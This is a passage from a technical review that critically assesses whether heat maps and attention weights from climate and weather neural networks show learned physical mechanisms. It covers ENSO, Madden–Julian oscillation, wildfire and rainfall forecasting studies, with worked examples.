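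That conclusion doesn't follow, because the index that defined the two classes is itself an average of sea surface temperatures over a box in the tropical Pacific. The input map includes this box, so a linear method could classify almost every month correctly by averaging the temperatures inside it. The linear method in the comparison reached 81.5% because it also counted temperatures elsewhere. It gave every location on Earth a coefficient for how strongly its temperature varies with the index, multiplied each coefficient by that month's anomaly, and added up the results. Suppose the box has a coefficient of 1 and a distant region has 0.5. In a month when the box is 0.6°C warmer than average and the distant region is 2°C colder, the sum is $0.6 - 1.0 = -0.4$, and the method classifies an El Niño month as La Niña.

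The heat maps also need careful reading. For the last step, from the first hidden layer to the input map, Toms and colleagues used the rule

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{w_{ij}^2}{\sum_{i'} w_{i'j}^2}\, R_j$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the weight between location $i$ and neuron $j$. The temperature at location $i$ does not appear in it. Each of the eight neurons therefore has one fixed pattern, and every heat map is a mixture of those eight patterns. The proportions do depend on the month, so the shift between the central and eastern Pacific is a real difference between events. But a location whose temperature is exactly average, and which therefore adds nothing to the result, can score as highly as one in the middle of the warm water.

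The broad, smooth shapes on the maps come partly from a strong penalty on squared weights during training. Toms and colleagues report that their conclusions held for penalties between 5 and 50.

For their second task, Toms and colleagues had the network forecast whether a point near the west coast of North America would be warmer or colder than average over a 60-day period centered two months ahead. It was right 67% of the time. The heat maps highlighted the tropical Pacific and the North Pacific, which earlier research had identified as sources of predictability for that coast. The training set had about 18,000 daily samples but only about 600 separate months of ocean temperature, because the researchers had interpolated the ocean maps from monthly data.

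They then varied the time between the ocean map and the air temperature and compared the heat maps with regression maps. When the ocean map preceded the air temperature by two to six months, the two looked alike. When both came from the same time, the heat map emphasized the North Pacific, while the regression map still emphasized the tropics. Earlier work had found that the North Pacific affects western North America separately from the tropics, which supports the heat map. This is better evidence than the ENSO result because the two methods disagreed and independent research supported one of them.

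It is still weak evidence of a mechanism. The regression treated each location separately, so it would highlight the tropics even if they mattered only through their correlation with the North Pacific. A linear regression on all the locations together could separate the effects of the two regions. The North Pacific dominated the network's map even when the ocean data came from 60 days after the air temperature, too late to have caused the warmth on land. The same winds may have warmed both the ocean and the land.

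Barnes, Toms and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Opportunities for Skillful Weather Prediction with Interpretable Neural Networks*, looked for ocean states that make the weather more predictable than usual. Their network, with two layers of eight neurons, used one month's sea surface temperatures to predict whether Seattle would be warmer or colder than average three months later. It was right in 62% of 168 test months, and in 82% of the most confident tenth of its forecasts. The average heat map for confident, correct forecasts highlighted the region of ENSO, which is well known to influence temperatures outside the tropics.

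The 82% accuracy comes from about 17 forecasts, a tenth of 168, of which 14 were right. If the true accuracy for these forecasts were 62%, at least 14 would be right by chance about 6% of the time, and more often if neighboring months resemble each other. The match with ENSO does not independently confirm the earlier study, which used the same ocean data, temperature data and grid point. Barnes and colleagues write in their abstract that the highlighted regions provide insight into physical mechanisms. They are more careful in their conclusion, where they state that the method alone does not account for causation and that a scientist would have to investigate the dynamics behind the map.

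### The Madden–Julian oscillation as a test case

The Madden–Julian oscillation is a disturbance in tropical cloud and rain that forms over the Indian Ocean and moves east over 30 to 60 days. Toms, Kashinath and colleagues (2021) used it to test explanation methods in *Testing the reliability of interpretable neural networks in geoscience* because scientists have documented its structure in hundreds of papers. They argue that researchers should try these methods on well-understood topics before using them to discover new patterns.

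Researchers conventionally divide the oscillation's eastward movement into eight phases. Toms and colleagues trained a separate network for each week of the year to identify the phase from 16 tropical fields. One was outgoing longwave radiation, the heat that Earth emits to space, which is lower where there are high clouds. The other 15 were winds, temperature, moisture and geopotential (a measure of the height of pressure levels) from a reanalysis. The training data covered 1980 to 2009, and the test data covered 2010 to 2016. The network for early January identified the correct phase 74% of the time and was within one phase 92% of the time.

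Relevance propagation and backward optimization both recovered the known structure, including eastward movement in the northern winter and northeastward movement in summer. The networks were nearly twice as accurate as a linear model, and Toms and colleagues again inferred that nonlinearity is important to the oscillation's structure. But they describe the average patterns from the networks and from linear methods as "remarkably similar", and suggest that the nonlinearity shows up in the differences between individual events.

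In a published review, *Interactive comment on "Testing the Reliability of Interpretable Neural Networks in Geoscience"* (2020), an anonymous referee called the comparison with linear regression unfair. The referee argued that scientists normally find the phase by projecting the data onto two fixed patterns, and that a regression that predicts the phase as a number from 1 to 8 must fail because phase 8 is next to phase 1. Toms and colleagues replied in *Authors' response to anonymous referee #1* that the referee had misunderstood their linear model, which had eight outputs, one per phase, and chose the largest. They also reported that the network was more accurate than the linear model in all eight phases, with 76.1% against 32.6% in phase 3, for example, and 39.8% against 27.1% in phase 4.

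The reply answers the objection about numbering, but it makes the linear model's poor result harder to explain. The index that defines the phases consists of two numbers, $p_1$ and $p_2$, each of them a weighted sum of the longwave radiation map. They give the position of the oscillation on a circle, with $p_1 = r\cos\theta$ and $p_2 = r\sin\theta$, and each phase is one eighth of the circle. If $\theta_k$ is the middle of phase $k$, a linear model can compute the scores

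$$s_k = p_1\cos\theta_k + p_2\sin\theta_k = r\cos(\theta - \theta_k)$$

The largest score always belongs to the correct phase, so a linear model with eight outputs can reproduce the definition almost exactly. Small errors remain because the two patterns change slightly over the year. The linear model was right only about a third of the time, probably because it was hard to fit. Each model had close to 90,000 inputs and at most 3,630 days of training data. The network performed better with such limited data, which is useful to know about networks but is little evidence about the oscillation.

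The matching map is unsurprising for the same reason. The definition of the target includes the expected pattern, and the longwave radiation was one of the inputs, so any accurate classifier would have to use information about that pattern.

The second referee, in another *Interactive comment* (2020) on the paper, recommended publication but pointed out that scientists are puzzled by how the oscillation starts, strengthens and moves, not by its phase. They also want to know why some events cross the islands of Southeast Asia while others die out there. In one theory, differences in moisture drive the oscillation eastward. In another, it is a large envelope of gravity waves, in which the eastward waves travel faster than the westward ones. Both theories are meant to explain the same cloud pattern, so a heat map that reproduces the pattern can't show which theory is right.

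This referee also asked what it meant to call a field "relevant" to the oscillation, and whether such a field controls the oscillation's strength. Toms and colleagues changed the wording to "important for the identification of the MJO" or similar, a much narrower claim.

Forecasting the Madden-Julian oscillation is a better test than identifying its phase, because the inputs don't already contain the answer. The small networks in *Using simple, explainable neural networks to predict the Madden-Julian oscillation* made skillful forecasts about 17 days ahead from October to March and 10 days ahead in the other months, and outperformed conventional linear models.

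### Predicting the year from a temperature map

Other studies train a network to predict the year of a temperature map. *Indicator patterns of forced change learned by an artificial neural network* (2020) introduced this design. Natural variability differs between climate simulations, so the network can succeed only by finding patterns of change that the simulations share.

In 2021, the climate scientists Zachary Labe and Elizabeth Barnes applied this design to three sets of simulations from one climate model, covering 1920 to 2080. In the first set, greenhouse gases and industrial aerosols both changed over time. The second set held greenhouse gases at their 1920 level, and the third instead held aerosols, which on balance cool the surface, at their 1920 level. Each set had 20 simulations that differed only by tiny changes to the starting state. For each set, they trained a network with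 two layers of 20 neurons on 16 simulations and tested it on the other four.

Relevance propagation highlighted the North Atlantic, the Southern Ocean and Southeast Asia, especially for years before the early 21st century. This result matches established science less closely than the other cases do. Physics explains why greenhouse gases warm the planet and aerosols mostly cool it, but it did not predict which regions would best identify the year.

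The networks detect a fingerprint of climate change, meaning a pattern that reveals its presence. A region can be a good fingerprint without causing anything, and even without warming very much. Suppose that the temperature in region $i$ rises by $a_i$ over a century and varies randomly from year to year with standard deviation $\sigma_i$. If the random variations in different regions are independent, the best unbiased linear estimate of the date gives each region a weight proportional to $a_i/\sigma_i^2$. Its average contribution to the estimate is then proportional to

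$$\frac{a_i^2}{\sigma_i^2}$$

A region that warms by 3°C but varies by 3°C scores 1, while one that warms by only 1°C but varies by 0.5°C scores 4. The heat map would highlight the second region, where the change is easier to see against the noise. Climate scientists have used this principle, called optimal fingerprinting, for decades.

The causal information in this study comes from the simulations, in which the modelers changed one influence while holding another fixed. Systematic differences between the three sets are therefore effects of that change in the simulated climate. A heat map helps locate these differences, as would a plain map of temperature trends.

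When tested on real temperatures, the network whose training simulations had constant aerosols made the predictions that correlated best with the actual years, even though real aerosols have changed a great deal since 1920 and are a known cause of temperature change. One possible reason is that the climate model exaggerates the cooling from aerosols. Either way, good predictions on observations did not mean that the network had learned from the right set of causes.

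*Robust detection and attribution of climate change under interventions* (2022) addresses a related problem. Greenhouse gases and aerosols both increased during much of the industrial era, so a model that estimates one of them from a temperature map may be relying on the other's effects. The method predicts one influence while treating the other as an "anchor", a variable whose changes should not disrupt the prediction. This makes the fingerprint more specific to its cause, although the model still infers the cause from its effects.

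### Cases from 2025 and 2026

The practice has since spread widely. Higgs and colleagues cite 2025 applications to the rapid strengthening of tropical cyclones, seasonal heatwaves and ancient South Asian monsoons, among other topics. Researchers have also reported that attention maps, and gradient maps of the European storm Xynthia, match known physics.

*A Physics-Guided AI Cascaded Corrector Model Significantly Extends Madden-Julian Oscillation Prediction Skill* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that corrects physical models' forecasts of the oscillation. The first part adjusts the forecast maps of longwave radiation and of winds at two heights. A fixed step then projects the corrected maps onto the two observed patterns that define the oscillation, which gives a two-number index that a second network refines. The corrections extended the range of skillful forecasts from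 33 to 39 days for a Chinese model, from 18 to 26 days for the European one and from 18 to 20 days for an American one.

Zhou and colleagues explained the system with Integrated Gradients, averaged the attribution scores between 15°S and 15°N, and compared the resulting curves with the two observed patterns. The correlations were 0.94 and 0.93. The researchers concluded that the system had learned the oscillation's real dynamics and not just a statistical fit.

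But the observed patterns are already part of the system. Let $e_i$ be the value of one pattern at location $i$ and $x_i$ the forecast anomaly there. If neither network had learned anything and both passed their inputs on unchanged, the index would be

$$p = \sum_i e_i x_i, \qquad \frac{\partial p}{\partial x_i} = e_i$$

A gradient map of this useless system would match the observed pattern perfectly. Integrated Gradients also multiplies the gradients by the anomaly, so its scores would contain the pattern as a factor but not be identical to it. Determining how much of the 0.94 comes from learning would require computing the same correlation for a system without the correcting networks. The reported significance above the 99% level is also hard to interpret, because these curves are so smooth that they contain far fewer independent values than grid points.

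The longer forecasts are a real achievement regardless of the explanation. Zhou and colleagues call the system a nonlinear mapper trained on historical data and warn that it may be less reliable during extreme El Niños or after large volcanic eruptions. A system that had learned the underlying dynamics should be more reliable in such conditions.

The ENSO study by Gan and colleagues from January 2026 is stronger evidence of a match, because the network's design doesn't favor any region. The map for one-month forecasts highlighted the tropical Pacific. In maps for longer forecasts, up to 16 months ahead, the highlighted area grew to include the tropical Indian and Atlantic Oceans and then became scattered. Surface temperature mattered more for short forecasts and heat stored in the upper ocean mattered more for long ones, which agrees with the recharge theory.

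Some of the spreading could come from how the maps are scaled. Gan and colleagues scaled the scores on every map to run from 0 to 1. For example, if the sensitivity is 10 in the Pacific and 1 in the Atlantic, dividing by the maximum puts the Atlantic at 0.1. If the Pacific's sensitivity then drops to 2 as the forecast gets harder, the Atlantic rises to 0.5 even though its sensitivity hasn't changed. The comparison between surface temperature and stored heat also uses scaled scores, so it could have the same problem.

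Gan and colleagues compared their method with three others and noted that its map was the most concentrated. A concentrated map is easier to read but not necessarily more accurate. A perturbation method, which alters parts of the input and records how the output changes, gave a similar map, and this is more useful evidence of accuracy.

ENSO forecasts for the spring months are unusually poor, and Gan and colleagues found that the highlighted area was wider for those months. They suggest that the difficulty may be inherent to ENSO or that the inputs may lack some necessary information. The map is compatible with both explanations, but more data would help only if the second is correct.

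### From a matching map to learned physics

A match with known physics is strong evidence that a network relies on a physical mechanism only if the match would be unlikely otherwise. Suppose a scientist thinks a network is equally likely to rely on a mechanism or only on a correlation, and that a sensible-looking map would appear 90% of the time in the first case and 80% in the second. Seeing such a map raises the probability of the mechanism from 50% to only 53%. If the map would appear just 20% of the time without the mechanism, the probability rises to 82%. These numbers are invented, but most of these case studies are closer to the 80% example, because correlations in the tropical Pacific are so strong that a network relying on correlations will usually highlight that region too.

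Fixing the expected pattern in advance makes an accidental match less likely. The researchers in the Madden–Julian study partly did this by choosing a phenomenon for its known structure, but they judged the agreement by eye. In the ENSO study, the heat map also showed some relevance in the North Pacific, which Toms and colleagues connected to a known correlation with the tropics. They also reported that the map from backward optimization differed from the observed one in the Atlantic, and noted that scientists don't usually count the Atlantic as part of the ENSO pattern. Both explanations are reasonable, but scientists have documented so many links between the oceans that they can find a precedent for almost any highlighted region after seeing the map.

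It also matters which maps researchers show. The average maps for Seattle and for the west coast forecasts cover only correct predictions. If the wrong predictions had produced the same map, the highlighted regions could not explain why the correct ones succeeded. Researchers can also select maps in a subtler way, by changing a network until its map makes sense. Gan and colleagues modified their network after its first map was meaningless, but they disclosed this, and the change also improved the forecasts, which is a check that does not depend on how the map looks. Other researchers have published heat maps that exposed faulty strategies, so some failures are published, but the fraction is unknown.

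Defenders of the practice can reply that a match on a familiar problem is meant to check the method, not to prove anything about the problem, much as a laboratory tests an instrument on a sample of known composition. Toms and colleagues make this argument for the Madden–Julian oscillation. It has some force, because passing the test rules out gross failures. If relevance propagation had highlighted Antarctica in the ENSO task, for example, something would have been wrong with the method, the network or the code.

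A successful test against known physics best supports using the same method on similar questions. After their test, Toms and colleagues used the same networks to study the seasons of the oscillation, and proposed that its extended winter runs from early November to late April, about a month later than the usual October to March. They assigned each week to winter or summer according to whether its optimized pattern correlated better with the pattern for 10 January or for 1 August. If the pattern changed at a steady rate between these two dates, this rule would put the boundaries at about 21 October and 21 April. Much of the proposed shift could therefore come from the choice of dates, although scientists generally regard them as the peaks of the two seasons. Averages of the observations for each week could test the proposal without a network.

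Success in these familiar cases is much weaker evidence that a method will work on less similar problems. The familiar cases have strong, large-scale signals, and in two of them the inputs contained the answer. Someone looking for an unknown teleconnection has a weak signal, few independent samples and many correlated regions. A method that works on a network that is right 100% of the time may not work on one that is right 62% of the time, like the one used for the Seattle forecasts.

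Another check would be to shuffle the targets, so that they no longer correspond to the input maps, and train the same network again, much as a laboratory runs a blank sample to check for false detections. If the new heat map still highlighted the tropical Pacific, the original match would be very weak evidence that the network had learned the physics, because the Pacific's large and coherent temperature swings would be enough to produce it.

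## What attention weights show in weather and climate transformers

Attention weights, unlike most of the maps in these case studies, are part of the forecast calculation. They are an exact record of one step inside the network, but researchers often read them as showing which places the forecast depends on.

### How a transformer computes attention

A transformer cuts its input into patches, called tokens, and represents each token as a list of numbers. In *AtmoRep*, Lessig, Luise and colleagues (2023) describe an atmospheric transformer with 3.5 billion parameters in which a typical token covers three hours and 9 by 9 grid points. In each layer, the network multiplies a token's list by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. To update token $i$, it compares the query $q_i$ with the key $k_j$ of every token and uses the results to mix the values $v_j$:

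$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp\big(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{E}\big)}{\sum_m \exp\big(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{E}\big)}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, v_j$$

Here $E$ is the length of the query. The first formula, the softmax, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and $a_{ij}$ is the attention weight of token $i$ on token $j$.

Suppose a network with three tokens, the Pacific, Indian and Atlantic Oceans, is updating the Pacific, and every query, key and value is a single number. If the Pacific's query is 1 and the three keys are 2, 1 and 0, the scores are 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each exponential by this total gives attention weights of 0.67 for the Pacific itself, 0.24 for the Indian Ocean and 0.09 for the Atlantic.

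Each layer runs several copies of this calculation, called heads, in parallel with different matrices. The layer combines the heads' outputs and adds the result to the token's old representation, which bypasses the heads through a shortcut called the residual path. Each token then passes through a small ordinary neural network before the next layer.

### From a weight to an effect

The weights say nothing about the values that they multiply. Let the values in the example be 0.1, 1 and −3:

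| Region | Attention weight | Value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pacific | 0.67 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| Indian Ocean | 0.24 | 1 | 0.24 |
| Atlantic | 0.09 | −3 | −0.27 |

The Atlantic has the smallest weight but the largest contribution in magnitude. That contribution is negative, which an attention map cannot show because attention weights are always positive. The output is also most sensitive to the Atlantic's score. A small increase in region $j$'s score changes the output at a rate of $a_j(v_j - o)$, where $o$ is the total output of 0.04. That rate is −0.27 for the Atlantic and 0.04 for the Pacific.

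The residual path can make all three contributions unimportant. If the Pacific's old representation was 5, attention changes it only to 5.04. That difference might have no effect on later layers, or it might be just enough to activate a neuron that determines the forecast.

Attention weights are also harder to interpret beyond the first layer. By the second layer, the Indian Ocean's token already contains information from the other two oceans, so a large weight on it is not necessarily a large weight on conditions in the Indian Ocean.

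### Attention rollout

Attention rollout tries to solve the problem of depth by following the weights back through all the layers to the input. Prapas, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *TeleViT1.0*, used it on a transformer that forecasts wildfires. They average the heads in each layer into one matrix $A^{(l)}$, add the identity matrix $I$ to stand for the residual path, rescale each row to add up to 1, and multiply the layers together. Since the rows of $A^{(l)}$ already add up to 1, the rescaling just divides by 2:

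$$\bar{A} = \prod_{l=1}^{L} \tfrac{1}{2}\big(A^{(l)} + I\big)$$

Suppose a model has two layers. In the first, the Indian Ocean puts half its attention on itself and half on the Atlantic. In the second, the Pacific puts half its attention on itself and half on the Indian Ocean. The Pacific never attends directly to the Atlantic, but rollout still gives the Atlantic a score of $0.25 \times 0.25 \approx 0.06$ for the route through the Indian Ocean.

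Rollout still leaves out the values, so it doesn't show the sign or size of each contribution. It also assumes that the residual path and the attention contribute equally in every layer, although in the example above the residual path supplied more than 99% of the new representation. In a network with eight layers, rollout gives the route that follows the residual path through every layer a score of $(1/2)^8$, or 0.4%, whatever the network has learned. Relevance propagation, which researchers have also applied to Aurora, includes the values.

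Averaging over heads discards more information. If one head puts a weight of 0.9 on the Indian Ocean and 0.1 on the Atlantic, and another does the reverse, the average is 0.5 for each, the same as if both heads had weighted the oceans equally. Two heads can also attend strongly to the same region but add opposite amounts to the output, so the region has a high average weight but no net effect.

### The dispute in language research

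Researchers who study language models argued about what attention weights show before attention maps became common in climate science. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) examined networks that classify texts or answer questions about them. Most were recurrent, meaning they read a text word by word and carry information forward.

Jain and Wallace compared each word's attention weight with its gradient and with the change in the output when they deleted the word. For the recurrent networks, attention correlated only weakly with both measures, while the two measures correlated much more strongly with each other. They then kept the trained network fixed and either shuffled its attention weights or searched for weights that were as different as possible from the originals but gave nearly the same prediction. They often found such weights, and concluded that one cannot say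 a model made a prediction because it attended to its inputs in a particular way. *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks* (2019) repeated the experiments on medical records and also found that most predictions stayed the same.

In the ocean example, changing the weights to 0, 0.76 and 0.24 reduces the Pacific's weight from 0.67 to 0 but leaves the output unchanged at $0.76 - 0.72 = 0.04$.

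Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the conclusion depends on the test and on what counts as an explanation. The argument from alternative weights assumes that weights explain a prediction only if no other weights could have led to it. But the network used the weights it computed, and they can describe how it reached its output even if other weights would have produced the same output.

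The test is also questionable because it doesn't check whether the network could have produced the replacement weights. AtmoRep, for example, processes 4,320 tokens at a time for most variables, and splits its 2,048-number representation among 16 heads, which leaves 128 numbers per head. The weights for one token can therefore be changed in more than 4,000 independent directions without changing the head's output. But the scores that determine those weights come from a query of only 128 numbers, so the network could never produce most of those alternatives. Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed an additional test that uses a simple diagnostic network to check whether a set of attention weights is valid.

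Both sides accept that very different weights can give nearly the same prediction. Jain and Wallace concede that there is no objective threshold for how strongly attention should correlate with other measures before it counts as an explanation. They also found that attention agreed better with those measures in a simple feed-forward network, which processes each word separately before the attention step, than in a recurrent network. A likely reason is that a recurrent network has already mixed information from neighboring words, so it matters less which of them the attention selects. Weather transformers mix their tokens in every layer, so they are more like recurrent networks in this respect.

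*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), which reviews the debate, recommends checking attention weights against the model's behavior before using them as explanations. For a climate network, that means changing the attention or the input and seeing whether the forecast changes as the attention map suggests.

### AtmoRep's wave and hurricane

Lessig and colleagues trained AtmoRep to fill in missing parts of a reanalysis. They describe its attention maps as "well aligned with physically relevant features" and give two examples, both using vorticity, the local spin of the air. One shows a large atmospheric wave over several time steps, and the other shows Hurricane Katrina on 26 August 2005, with a separate map for each of 16 attention heads. As far as they knew, nobody had established such a match in Earth system science before.

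The maps may not show where the network gets its information. Lessig and colleagues define an attention map as the matrix of scores before the softmax, and they average it over all the keys. At location $i$ this gives

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} q_i \cdot k_j = q_i \cdot \bar{k}$$

where $N$ is the number of tokens and $\bar{k}$ is the average key. Since $\bar{k}$ is the same everywhere, all the contrast on the map comes from each location's own query. Air in a hurricane spins unusually fast, so its query probably differs from the queries of the calmer air around it, even if the network never uses the storm to predict anything else. Taking the average after the softmax would not help, because each location's weights add up to 1 and the map would be blank. To see which places the network draws on most, one would have to average the weights over the queries.

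The maps also come from the last block of the network, where the representations must contain the predicted vorticity, so we should expect them to resemble the vorticity field somewhat. In the wave example, the researchers hid the last two time steps from the network, so a match at those steps could simply reflect a good forecast. Lessig and colleagues also describe the wave maps in one place as the attention of a single head and in another as an average over heads, so it is unclear how many heads the maps show.

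They did not measure the match or alter the attention to see how the forecast changed. One could block attention to the tokens that contain Katrina, rerun the forecast, and compare the loss of accuracy with that from blocking attention to an equally large area of calm weather.

In a separate experiment, Lessig and colleagues gave AtmoRep weather data from 2017 to 2022 labeled with dates from 1979 to 1984. The distribution of predicted vorticity shifted toward that of the earlier period, though by less than the real difference between the periods. This result, obtained without an attention map, is direct evidence that the network uses the date.

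### Removing inputs from an ENSO transformer

In *A self-attention–based neural network for three-dimensional multivariate modeling*, Zhou and Zhang (2023) trained 3D-Geoformer, a transformer that forecasts the tropical Pacific, on simulations from 23 climate models. The model uses 12 months of wind stress and ocean temperature at seven depths to predict the same fields for the next 20 months. Its forecasts of the main ENSO index up to 18 months ahead have a correlation above 0.5 with observations.

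To find out what the network relies on, Zhou and Zhang removed parts of its input and measured the loss of skill. They averaged the results over seven networks that differed only in their starting weights, so the findings don't depend on a single training run. With all wind anomalies removed, the forecast started in February 2015 missed the very strong El Niño at the end of that year. For forecasts up to a year ahead, winds over the central Pacific mattered more than winds farther east or west. Ocean temperatures away from the equator mattered mainly for forecasts more than ten months ahead.

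Zhou and Zhang conclude that the network represents the Bjerknes feedback, in which warm water in the eastern Pacific weakens the trade winds and the weaker winds allow further warming. These experiments are better evidence than an attention map because they measure an effect on the forecast. They show that the network's forecasts depend on wind data, as they would if it had learned the feedback. But a network could also use the wind as a sign that an El Niño is already developing, without representing how wind and ocean act on each other. The test also combines average winds with an ocean that may already be close to El Niño conditions, and the two may rarely occur together.

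Leaving out the eastern Pacific winds slightly improved forecasts more than six months ahead, and leaving out the temperatures away from the equator improved forecasts of less than six months that started between January and June. In these cases the network was relying on relationships that made its forecasts worse. It may have learned them from errors in the climate models, since Zhou and Zhang trained it on climate model simulations and tested it on a reanalysis.

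Zhou and Zhang attribute the network's ability to connect distant regions partly to its attention mechanism. Their experiments change the inputs but not the attention mechanism, so they cannot separate its role from that of the rest of the network.

### Wildfires and distant climate

The wildfire network, TeleViT, predicts which areas will burn up to four months ahead. It receives 25 local tokens describing the target region in detail, 72 global tokens describing the whole Earth coarsely, and 100 tokens for ten climate indices over ten months. Prapas and colleagues found that local tokens got the highest average attention and the indices generally the least, regardless of how far ahead the forecast was. They concluded that the network relies mainly on local information and uses the rest as general context.

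They also trained versions of the network without some of the inputs. The table gives their scores, where 1 is perfect, alongside a baseline that uses only how often each place has burned at that time of year.

| Input | Current 8-day period | About four months ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Historical frequency only | 0.572 | 0.572 |
| Local | 0.617 | 0.582 |
| Local and indices | 0.622 | 0.585 |
| Local and global | 0.623 | 0.603 |
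| All three | 0.630 | 0.602 |

Adding the global maps to the local input accounts for about a tenth of the improvement over historical frequency for the current period, and about two-thirds at four months. The attention weights did not reflect this change, since attention stayed mostly local in both cases. This is possibly because most of any forecast depends on where fires usually occur, which local information is enough to determine, and the global maps help only with the small part that is hard to predict. The exact fractions are uncertain because the networks were trained separately and tested on a single year.

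The average weights also depend on how Prapas and colleagues calculated them. There are almost three times as many global tokens as local ones, so the global tokens could receive more attention in total even if each one got only half as much. Rollout also raises the average for local tokens, because it adds an identity matrix that increases each token's weight on itself. If every layer spread its attention evenly over all 197 tokens, rollout would still give a local token a weight of 0.009 on itself and 0.005 on every other token. Rollout therefore accounts for some of the local tokens' higher average and some of their greater spread.

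Prapas and colleagues report that, in a forecast of fires in southeastern Africa, some attention went to East Asia and to the state of the Arctic Oscillation, a pattern of northern air pressure, two months earlier. They warn that this does not imply a mechanism, and that the weights on distant regions are too small and too similar to be worth ranking.

Prapas and colleagues used Integrated Gradients to find out which variables mattered. Attention weights cannot show this because each token for a region combines all of that region's variables. Among the local variables, vegetation was the most important for immediate forecasts, while population density, soil moisture and sea surface temperature were the most important at four months. Population density barely changes in four months, so it can help predict where fires are likely but not when. Solar radiation dominated the global inputs, and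 the researchers suggest that the network uses it as an indicator of the season. If so, much of the benefit of the global maps may be unrelated to teleconnections. The researchers did not change the attention in the trained network or use Integrated Gradients to check how much each of the three kinds of input contributed.

### Teleconnections written into the attention

Some designers build expected teleconnections into the network. Suppose the designers of the three-ocean network expect the Atlantic to affect the Pacific and add 1 to the Atlantic's score. The scores become 2, 1 and 1, and the Atlantic's weight rises from 0.09 to 0.21 before the network has learned anything about the Atlantic. Training can strengthen or cancel this advantage, but a map that highlights the Atlantic partly reflects the designers' assumption. A result that goes against the design is more informative. Prapas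 and colleagues supplied climate indices because they expected teleconnections to help, but the network gave the indices little attention and its forecasts improved only slightly. They report that it ignored known teleconnections and learned weak or meaningless associations with several indices.

*Leveraging Teleconnections with Physics-Informed Graph Attention Networks for Long-Range Extreme Rainfall Forecasting* (Chobtham, Sarinnapakorn and colleagues, 2025) restricts attention more tightly. Its network forecasts monthly rainfall at 74 stations in Thailand up to a year ahead. In this graph network, a station can attend only to the stations and climate indices that the designers linked to it. They linked an index to a group of stations if its correlation with rainfall was above 0.4. They also used a Granger test, which checks whether an index's past values improve a prediction based on past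 rainfall, and added some links on expert advice.

Chobtham and colleagues say that the average attention weights show "physically meaningful patterns", such as the influence of the southwest monsoon in northern Thailand. But an index without a link has a weight of zero by design, and every linked index had already passed a test or been approved by an expert. The weights can therefore rank the chosen indices but cannot confirm that the choice was right. The monsoon index is the difference between two sea surface temperatures, with no seasonal average subtracted, so a high weight on it could mean that the network uses it to track the time of year. For one group of stations in the south, the researchers say the attention goes to two monsoon indices, but their table of the correlations behind the links lists neither index for that group.

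The researchers did not change the attention or remove an index to test this interpretation, but their accuracy figures allow a rough check. Averaged over the 11 groups of stations, the full system scores 69.5%, compared with 64.5% for a recurrent network without attention. The full system also includes a formula for rain over mountains and a statistical correction for extreme rainfall. Without these additions, the attention network scores 64.3%, so its attention to climate indices gives it no clear advantage in accuracy over the recurrent network.

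The transformer by Lyu, Zhang and Liu (2025), in *Physics-Informed Teleconnection-Aware Transformer for Global Subseasonal-to-Seasonal Forecasting*, leaves more to the data. It forecasts global weather averages three to six weeks ahead. The designers provide a set of vectors to represent teleconnection patterns, and the network learns their contents in training. For each forecast, the network mixes these vectors according to the current state of the atmosphere and turns the mixture into an extra query $q^{tel}$. The score becomes

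$$\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{E}} + \lambda\,\frac{q^{tel} \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{E}} = \frac{(q_i + \lambda q^{tel}) \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{E}}$$

with $\lambda = 0.2$. The right-hand side shows that the mechanism adds the same vector to every query. It can raise or lower the general importance of token $j$, but the extra term does not depend on which token the network is updating. A teleconnection links particular pairs of regions, and this term by itself cannot represent such a link.

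The tokens are also too coarse for most teleconnections. Each is the average of a latitude band, so warming of 3°C across a third of the tropics gives the same average as warming of 1°C all the way around. In Lyu and colleagues' network, the tropical Indian Ocean and western Pacific share the same tokens, and an eastward shift of the Madden–Julian oscillation along the equator leaves the averages unchanged. Lyu and colleagues nevertheless suggest that attention could emphasize links between either of these regions and distant ones during a Madden–Julian event.

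When Lyu and colleagues removed the teleconnection mechanism, the error in the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface (a standard measure of large-scale weather patterns) rose by about 5.5% at both weeks three to four and weeks five to six. They write that the mechanism becomes more valuable further ahead, but its benefit for this variable was about the same in both periods. At weeks five and six, removing the component that separates large and small scales raised the error by 9%, and removing the simplified physical equations raised it by 6%. The mechanism therefore helps the forecast about as much as other parts of the network do, but these results don't establish that its vectors represent teleconnections. A more direct test would be to check whether particular vectors get more weight during El Niño or another known pattern, and whether swapping in vectors from a different year makes the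 forecast worse in the regions that pattern affects.

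## Case studies in which networks relied on non-causal correlations

The best-documented case of a climate network relying on a non-causal correlation involves a learned parameterization, and researchers found it because their simulations crashed. The output of a learned parameterization changes the simulated atmosphere, which the network then receives as its next input minutes of simulated time later. Most of the networks described so far make a forecast and stop, so people may not notice when a correct forecast rests on the wrong correlation.

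### Convection inferred from the air above it

In *Spatially Extended Tests of a Neural Network Parametrization Trained by Coarse-graining*, Brenowitz and Bretherton (2019) trained a network to represent thunderstorms and other small-scale processes inside grid boxes 160 km wide. The training data came from 80 days of a simulation of an ocean-covered planet on a 4 km grid, fine enough for storm systems to form without a parameterization. For each column of air, the network received the temperature and humidity at 34 heights, the sea surface temperature and the incoming sunlight. It predicted how fast small-scale processes were heating and moistening each layer.

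A similar network had worked well in a single column of air with prescribed surroundings. But when the researchers coupled the new network to a model of the whole atmosphere, extremely wet storms one grid cell wide appeared in the tropics, and the simulation crashed within days.

To find the cause, they computed the network's linear response function, which is a gradient map for every output at once:

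$$J_{ij} = \frac{\partial f_i}{\partial x_j}$$

Here $f_i$ is the heating or moistening of one layer and $x_j$ is the temperature or humidity of another. They evaluated it for the average column at the equator and compared it with matrices that Kuang published in 2018. Kuang derived those matrices by perturbing a cloud-resolving simulation and measuring its response, so they should show cause and effect in the simulated atmosphere.

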